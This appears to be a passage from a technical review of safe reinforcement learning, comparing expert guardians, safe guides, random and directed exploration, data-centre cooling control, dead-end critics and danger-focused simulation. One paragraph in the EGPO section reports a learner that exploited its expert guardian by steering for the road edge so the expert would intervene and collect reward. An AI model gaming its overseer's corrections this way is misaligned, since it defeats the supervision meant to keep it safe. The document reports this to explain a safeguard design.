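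A fallback policy need not come from an expert in the same task. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), from the Delft group that developed WCSAC, describes a *safe guide* trained in a simulator or laboratory, where violations are acceptable. The guide's training includes a limit on cost and a reward for exploring widely, but no information about the real task. Once the task is known, a second policy, the student, starts each episode, and the guide takes over at the first unsafe step for the rest of the episode. The student also earns a bonus for acting like the guide, and this bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer.

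In three Safety Gym tasks with ten seeds each, this was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on the new task. The guide takes over after the first unsafe step, so the method suits a limit on total cost but would not help where one unsafe step is a disaster. Yang and colleagues do not count the samples or violations from the guide's own training in the comparison.

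They also tried collecting all the data with the guide. That was safe, but the student did not learn a safe optimal policy, so it needs some experience of its own. Collecting all the data with the student led to about the same final policy but broke the limit early on. A guide trained without the reward for exploring was just as safe, but the student needed more interactions to find a good policy. Initialising two standard learners with a pretrained policy did not make them any safer. Training for the new reward can erase a safe starting policy unless something continues to enforce the limit.

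### An expert who takes over

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes EGPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which an expert supervises the learner as a driving instructor supervises a student, taking over when necessary. Whenever the learner proposes an action that the expert would be very unlikely to choose, the expert acts instead. The learner trains on these corrections as well as on its own driving.

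A learner can exploit an expert guardian. When Peng and colleagues put no limit on interventions, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road, because the expert would take over and earn the reward. When tested without the expert, it completed no journeys. EGPO therefore penalizes each intervention, using a Lagrangian weight to limit how many occur.

In the main experiment, the expert was a trained policy that completed 86 per cent of simulated test journeys and averaged 1.26 collisions per journey. After about 200,000 steps, EGPO learners completed 85 per cent with 0.56 collisions, and they had almost no collisions during training. The best of three constrained learners completed 65 per cent with 2.21 collisions. A policy trained only to imitate 250,000 expert steps had 0.13 collisions but completed 57 per cent of journeys. It drove at 15 kilometres an hour, compared with an average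 of 27.5 for EGPO.

Peng and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule in place of the comparison with the expert. Under this rule, the expert took over whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Completed journeys fell from 85 to 57 per cent, and collisions rose to 0.91. The researchers explain that hand-written rules can hardly cover every dangerous situation.

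In a smaller trial on a single map, a person acted as the guardian:

| | Training steps | Total cost in training | Journeys completed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 95% |
| Copy of the human's driving | 15,000 | – | 0% |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 200,000 | 285.1 | 60% |
| SAC with Lagrangian | 185,000 | 452.5 | 94% |
| EGPO with human guardian | 15,000 | 6.14 | 90% |

The guardian cut the total safety cost by a factor of 74 compared with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method. Most of that reduction came from needing a twelfth as many steps, and the rest from a sixfold drop in cost per step. The copy used as many steps as EGPO, all of them driven by the person, and learned nothing useful. A short recording of good driving was much less useful for training than the same amount of a learner's own driving, corrected where it went wrong. The trial is small, and its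 reported spread is what single pass-or-fail journeys would produce, so it gives little evidence of how much results vary between training runs or drivers.

Peng and colleagues prove a bound on failures during training that is proportional to the supervising expert's chance of acting unsafely at each step. When they used experts that completed 60 and 30 per cent of journeys, training became more dangerous and the learners earned less reward. They suspect that a poor expert intervenes too erratically for the learner to make sense of the signal.

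### Advice when the learner is uncertain

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) object to guardians of this kind because an expert outside its competence may replace reasonable actions with poor ones. In their method, the learner's uncertainty determines when the expert acts. The learner consists of several networks that each predict the range of possible rewards. The expert steps in if the networks disagree more than usual, which indicates an unfamiliar state, or if the bad outcomes predicted for the intended action vary more than usual, which indicates risk.

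The expert then keeps control for five steps, which gives the learner a whole manoeuvre rather than a single correction. After that, the expert cannot step in again for five steps. An action earns the same reward whether the expert or the learner takes it, so the learner can learn that its own action is better than the expert's.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator at junctions without traffic lights. The expert was the simulator's rule-based traffic controller, which had access to the position of every vehicle. These are the shares of crossings that the finished policies completed on unseen junctions:

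| Share of training in which advice is available | Dense traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67% | 55% |
| 25% | 69% | 58% |
| 50% | 74% | 61% |
| 75% | 64% | 47% |

Too much advice was worse than none, because the learner came to depend on an expert that was absent from the tests. Letting the learner end the advice early, when its own action looked better than the expert's, raised the 64 per cent to 72. The gain at 50 per cent is modest, given that each figure has a standard deviation of roughly three to nine points over three seeds and repeated tests. The results cover only finished policies, so they do not show whether the advice prevented crashes during training. Even the best policy failed to complete about a quarter of its crossings in dense traffic.

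### Samples against expert hours

A learner usually needs fewer samples to become competent with expert demonstrations than with constrained sampling alone. Its final performance tends to be about the same as the expert's, and the expert's time costs money.

The expert's skill limits a learner most when the learner only copies, because it has no reward signal that could reveal a better action. EGPO uses reward and still finished at 85 per cent against the expert's 86, although it was safer. A learner that acts very differently from the expert triggers an intervention, so it collects little data on better routes that the expert would never take. SOOPER avoids this limit by judging an action by its predicted cost, regardless of how much it differs from what the expert would do.

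Some of the savings disappear once the samples used to train the expert are counted. The expert in EGPO's main experiment was a policy trained with a Lagrangian method in batches of 160,000 steps, so a single batch was equal to most of the learner's entire budget. One of SOOPER's prior policies came from 2 million recorded steps. These samples matter less if a simulator produced them or if many learners will use the policy. For a single learner on a single task, they may outnumber the samples saved. Human experts avoid this problem because they already know how to drive.

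A human guardian's time is the larger burden. Peng and colleagues equate 200,000 steps with 11 hours of driving, so the 15,000 steps with a human guardian took about 50 minutes. The guardian had to watch throughout but drove for only a small part of that time. The SAC learner reached a similar standard in about ten hours with nobody watching and a training cost of 452.5. In a simulator, SAC is the better choice because computer time costs less than a driver. On a real car, the guardian would be the better choice, because few teams could afford the collisions and 50 minutes of an instructor's time would cost little.

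## Random exploration, and seeking danger on purpose in simulation

A learner that acts at random needs no expert, baseline policy or model of the machine. It also tries actions that an expert never would. If it chooses among five actions with equal probability, it tries each one about 200 times in 1,000 visits to the same state.

This broad coverage is only local, because random actions rarely take the machine far. Suppose each step has a 5 per cent chance of ending the episode in a crash. About 36 per cent of episodes would survive 20 steps (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), but only about 0.6 per cent would survive 100. A team would have to run about 17,000 episodes to record 100 complete 100-step ones. The crashes also skew the data towards early steps, with about half of the samples coming from the first 14 steps and only 1 per cent from the last 20 of the 100.

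Random exploration can be impractical even where nothing is dangerous. If a task has two actions per step and only one correct sequence of 20 actions, choosing at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about once in a million.

*Directed exploration* needs far fewer episodes on the same task. A directed learner records what it has tried and seeks out what it has not. If it can tell the states apart and each action always has the same result, every failed episode rules out one wrong action. There are only 20 wrong actions, so it succeeds by the 21st episode. Even if a safety limit multiplied this by 100, the learner would need at most 2,100 episodes, about 1/500 as many as random choice needs.

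So a safe learner isn't necessarily slower than a random one. The factor of (H/κ)² for OptPess-LP comes from comparing it with directed learners, not random ones. But directed exploration isn't safe in itself. If every wrong action in the example were fatal, the directed learner could crash 20 times before it succeeded.

### Random play in Pommerman

*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) studied how often random exploration ends in catastrophe in Pommerman, a computer game based on Bomberman. Players move around a grid and place bombs to clear obstacles and kill opponents. A bomb explodes after ten steps and kills anyone its flames reach, including the player who placed it.

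From a typical starting position, a player who places a bomb and then moves at random has about a 40 per cent chance of dying in the explosion. At that rate, the player survives five bombs about 8 per cent of the time and ten bombs about 0.6 per cent. In the worst case that Kartal and colleagues describe, the player places a powerful bomb at the end of a corridor. The player then has five possible actions at each of nine steps, and only one of the 5⁹ (nearly two million) sequences leads to safety. Looking one step ahead does not help much, because a wrong move has no visible effect until the bomb explodes.

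These deaths end the learner's episodes and also mislead it. It finds that placing bombs usually leads to a loss, so it often stops placing them, although it needs them to beat a competent opponent. *Pommerman* (2018), which describes the game as a research benchmark, reports that two standard learning methods failed against the default opponent unless they had very large batches and extra rewards for intermediate progress.

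Kartal and colleagues added a simple planner to help the learner. They used a smaller board with two players and ran 24 copies of the learner in parallel, all updating one shared network. In one copy, the planner chose the moves. Before each move, it simulated 75 short games in which the players moved at random, to find which moves tended to end well. They trained the network to imitate the planner's moves as well as to win.

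The learner improved faster and ended with a better policy with the planner than without it. A planner that simulated 150 games per move did no better and sometimes did worse. Kartal and colleagues suspect it was too slow to provide enough examples early on. Each result comes from three runs. The runs were matched by training time, not by number of samples, and the planner's simulated games were extra experience, so the comparison doesn't show how many samples the method saves.

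The planner relies on random moves. They are useful there because each simulated game starts from the position where the player must decide, and a simulated death uses only computing time.

### Random control within a safe range

Random exploration can also work well on real equipment if no single action is dangerous and the learner does not have to find a long sequence of correct actions. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used it at Google to learn how fans and water valves affect the temperature and air pressure around servers. Every 30 seconds, their program changed each fan speed and valve opening by the rule

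$$u_{t+1}=\max\{u_{\min},\,\min\{u_{\max},\,u_t+v_t\}\},\qquad v_t\sim\text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta).$$

Here $u_t$ is the present setting, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the limits of the safe range, and Δ is the largest permitted change. For example, if a fan may run at 40 to 80 per cent of full speed and Δ is 5, then for a fan at 78 per cent the rule picks a random speed between 73 and 83 and lowers anything above 80 to 80. The limit on each change protects the equipment from wear.

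Lazic and colleagues based the safe range on historical data. When there is no such data, they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually, much as a learner expands a safe set. The range limits the actions, not the temperatures, so it protects the servers only if the designers know which settings keep the room cool enough.

The team fitted the same kind of model to three data sets and used each model to control the cooling for about a day. At every step, the controller picked settings that the model predicted would keep temperature and pressure near their targets at low cost. These are the average costs of power and water, on the controller's own scale, for readings close to the targets:

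| Data behind the model | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings within the safe range | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Routine operation by the existing controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| Settings that looked best at the time, within a safe range | 3 hours | 140.4 |

The routine data set was 56 times as large as the random one but led to a 7 per cent higher cost. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed offset from the temperature of the incoming water. Lazic and colleagues explain that a model may learn this relationship instead of the effect of the fans and valves. The third data set shows that staying within a safe range is not enough, since its settings also did so, but without deliberate exploration.

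The advantage of random data over routine data is uncertain, because conditions changed from day to day. Across all readings, the average costs were almost equal, 115.9 with random data and 116.6 with routine data, although the model based on routine data missed its targets more often. The disadvantage of the third data set is clearer, because its model had the highest cost at both high and low server loads, with both warmer and cooler water.

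Three hours of exploration, only 360 time steps, was enough partly because Lazic and colleagues used a simple linear model and knew the building's layout. They assumed that conditions at each point depend only on nearby equipment and that similar parts of the floor behave alike, so data from dozens of cooling units helped fit the same few parameters. They expect a neural network to need more than a few hours of exploration.

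*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a cost reduction of 17.9 per cent from this work. That matches the drop in the controller's cost measure, from 142.2 with the existing controllers to 116.7 with the new one. The measured saving in dollars was 6 per cent, or about 9 per cent when the new controller directly regulated the air in front of the servers. The 2026 paper also cites energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent at another data centre, where Zhan and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data. Recorded data can therefore be enough in some plants, presumably if past settings varied sufficiently.

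### Demonstrations against data collected without a teacher

A team without an expert can also let a learner practise a variety of behaviours before giving it a task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) compared data from this practice with data from a hand-written controller. In both cases, the learner estimated a safe region from the data and then explored within it. The task was to steer a simulated point around a block to a goal.

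Each data set contained 200 recorded runs. Half reached the goal and half were deliberately steered into the block, because the learner needs examples of violations to find the edge of the safe region. The learner started better and reached the goal reliably in fewer episodes with the controller's data. It started more slowly with the more varied data, but had a larger safe region after 50 episodes of further training. Quessy and colleagues attribute the larger region to the greater diversity of the runs. They show the difference in plots for a single simple task and don't report how many samples either data set saved.

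The practice data came from a learner that earned rewards for developing four distinguishable behaviours and for visiting states according to their distance from the goal, so the data were neither random nor entirely unsupervised. Quessy and colleagues also had to add a penalty for hitting the block and a bonus for reaching the goal, because the learner otherwise got stuck against the block. This training took 4 million simulated steps, or 20,000 for each of the 200 recordings. The hand-written controller needed no training, but someone had to design it.

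When the learner saw only images, it never reached the goal with fewer than 125 recordings from the controller. Its early failures shrank the estimated safe region until the learner stopped leaving the starting point. Quessy and colleagues largely fixed this by deleting the latest 25 episodes from the data whenever the return was too low. The learner then needed only 25 recordings. But deleting failed episodes may also remove evidence of real danger, so the method suits a simulator better than a physical machine.

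### Random data as a source of failures

Taking random actions is an easy way to collect varied failures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) needed such failures to train a safety critic before the learner began its task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*. The critic is trained to detect *dead ends*, states from which no policy can avoid failure, such as a car moving too fast to stop before a wall.

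Zhang and colleagues collected one million transitions from SAC, an unconstrained learner, and another million from random actions. They added the random data because SAC's failures tended to be similar, and a critic trained only on those might miss other kinds of crash. They kept only the 100 steps before each violation, since earlier steps had less to do with safety.

They used these data to train a recovery policy, which takes over when the critic judges the learner's action too dangerous. The critic estimates how dangerous an action is if the recovery policy acts afterwards. In an earlier method, Recovery RL, the estimate was based on the learner continuing to act. Zhang and colleagues compare the earlier approach to a beginner who has driven off several narrow roads and concludes that all narrow roads are dangerous. With an expert ready to take over, the beginner could keep practising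 on them.

The critic counts a failure as 1 and multiplies this by a discount factor for each step before it happens. If the factor is 0.9 and every dead end leads to failure within 10 steps, an action that enters a dead end scores at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An action that leaves a way out scores 0 if the recovery policy takes it. A threshold of about 0.35 separates the two kinds of action exactly only if the estimates are perfect and actions have no random effects. The team used a small threshold to allow for errors.

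They tested the method on several Safety Gym tasks and ended each episode at the first violation. These are the results for PointGoal, with the final policies tested over 500 episodes:

| Method | Violations in online training | Reward in tests | Test episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 12,375 | 12.6 | 75% |
| WCSAC | 5,739 | 7.8 | 5.5% |
| Recovery RL | 408 | 1.2 | 7.8% |
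| Dead-end avoidance | 236 | 14.1 | 3.5% |
| Trained only on recorded data | 0 | 12.7 | 76% |

The new method cut violations by 98 per cent compared with SAC and earned slightly more reward. On the Doggo robot, however, it had more training violations than Recovery RL (706 against 546) and earned less than half of SAC's reward.

The violation counts leave out the failures in the recorded data. If the two million transitions are what remained after filtering, each violation accounts for at most 100 of them, so the data contain at least 20,000 violations. On hardware, those 20,000 would far outnumber the violations avoided later.

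Training a policy only on recorded data added no violations, but the policy failed in 76 per cent of test episodes. When Zhang and colleagues added their critic and recovery policy, still training only on recorded data, failures fell to 4 per cent and the reward fell from 12.7 to 9.9. In this task, data full of failures were therefore more useful for learning to recognise and escape danger than for learning a safe policy directly.

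### Drawing more samples near danger

In a simulator, a team can seek danger on purpose instead of avoiding it. If a self-driving car comes dangerously close to another vehicle once in 1,000 journeys and crashes in a tenth of those cases, ordinary simulation produces one crash per 10,000 journeys. Starting each episode at a dangerous approach produces one crash per ten episodes and gives the learner 1,000 times as many chances per episode to practise avoiding a crash.

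Such sampling can distort the learner's estimate of risk when it changes the consequences of an action in a given state. Making other drivers swerve 100 times as often does this, whereas starting more episodes near danger does not. Suppose a route earns 10 extra units of reward but has a one-in-1,000 chance of a crash that loses 1,000 units. The expected loss is 1 unit, so the route is worth taking. If the simulator makes the crash 100 times as likely, the expected loss appears to be 100 units and the learner will avoid the route. To correct for this, the team can count each of those simulated crashes as one hundredth of a crash.

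One way to find dangerous situations is to look for *counterexamples*. In the formal checking of random systems, a counterexample is a set of paths whose combined probability is high enough to prove that a policy breaks its safety requirement. For example, if the limit is a 1 per cent chance of collision and a model predicts 1.3 per cent, three paths to a collision with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 per cent are enough to show that the policy fails, because they add up to 1.1 per cent. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) uses counterexamples in training so that the learner can concentrate on the situations responsible for most of the predicted risk.

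If the learner in the example eliminates the first path without creating new ones, its predicted collision rate drops to 0.7 per cent, which meets the limit. The team has to repeat the check after each change, because a policy that avoids one collision may cause another. Counterexamples come from a model, so they cannot include hazards that the model leaves out.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, look for states whose safety is in doubt. They first train a policy in the ordinary way and record 1,000 of its runs. From these runs they compute two *barrier certificates*, functions that mark a region of states as safe. One certificate is stricter than the other, and the states in doubt are those that only the less strict one marks as safe.

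A neural network then generates states similar to the doubtful ones, and the algorithm looks up which recorded runs passed through them. It restarts training from the initial states of those runs, so the learner encounters similar situations more often. Prashant and Easwaran expect that starting directly in the doubtful states would need fewer samples, but this requires an expert's help or a simulator that allows almost any starting state.

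They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, Ant. Every learner first trained for 100,000 episodes, after which the calculated bounds on the chance of a violation were 11 and 41 per cent. Each learner then trained for another 100,000 episodes by a different method. These are some of the results, averaged over several seeds:

| Second half of training | Bounds on the chance of a violation | Reward (scaled) |
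|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20–45% | 0.81 |
| Random actions 20% of the time | 22–48% | 0.77 |
| Random disturbances to the robot's motion | 12–51% | 0.74 |
| Increasingly difficult adversarial training | 9–24% | 0.96 |
| Restarts that lead to doubtful states | 9–18% | 0.94 |

Random exploration left the upper bound higher than before, while directed restarts more than halved it. The method also lowered the bounds on the cart-and-pole task, from 21–48 per cent to 10–15 per cent. An upper bound of 18 per cent would still fail the York collision requirement, even on the lenient reading that allows a collision in one mission in ten. Adversarial training came fairly close to the method's result on Ant, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from practising difficult situations, however the team finds them.

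Another approach is to run the ordinary simulation but discard most of the data. Zhang and colleagues took the idea of keeping only the steps before a violation from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which is about testing self-driving cars. If a crash happens once in a million steps and the 100 steps before it matter, only one sample in 10,000 is useful for learning about crashes. Training on those samples alone saves a great deal of computation and keeps uneventful driving from outweighing the few informative steps. The simulator still has to generate just as many steps, unless the team also makes dangerous situations more frequent.

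A filter also needs to keep near misses. If 1,000 close approaches include 10 crashes and the filter keeps only those 10, every close approach in the data ends in a crash. The learner would overestimate the risk a hundredfold and lose the 990 examples of how to escape.

### When the simulator is wrong near the limit

Data from near the limit are also the most sensitive to errors in the simulator. A car's braking distance is

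$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 metres a second, a car needs 7.3 metres to stop if μ is 0.7 and 10.2 metres if it is 0.5. Suppose the simulator uses 0.7 and the real road has 0.5. A learner that always brakes 15 metres from an obstacle is safe on both. One that has practised braking at 8 metres, because this saves time and never causes a simulated crash, will hit the obstacle on the real road.

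More simulated samples make this worse if they help the learner find the exact limit of the simulated car. The team can instead vary the friction between episodes, much as SBSRL tests policies on several possible models. If μ ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, a policy that is safe in every episode has to start braking at least 12.7 metres away. This protects the real car only if its friction lies within that range, so someone still has to measure the friction of the real road.

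Real data for checking a simulator are scarcest near accidents, where accuracy matters most. Prashant and Easwaran's bounds also assume that training runs are representative of runs in deployment, so an upper bound of 18 per cent in the simulator may not hold for a real robot with different friction, sensors or starting positions. Before relying on such a bound, a team would have to compare simulated and real runs at a safe distance from the limit, then move closer only while the two still agree.
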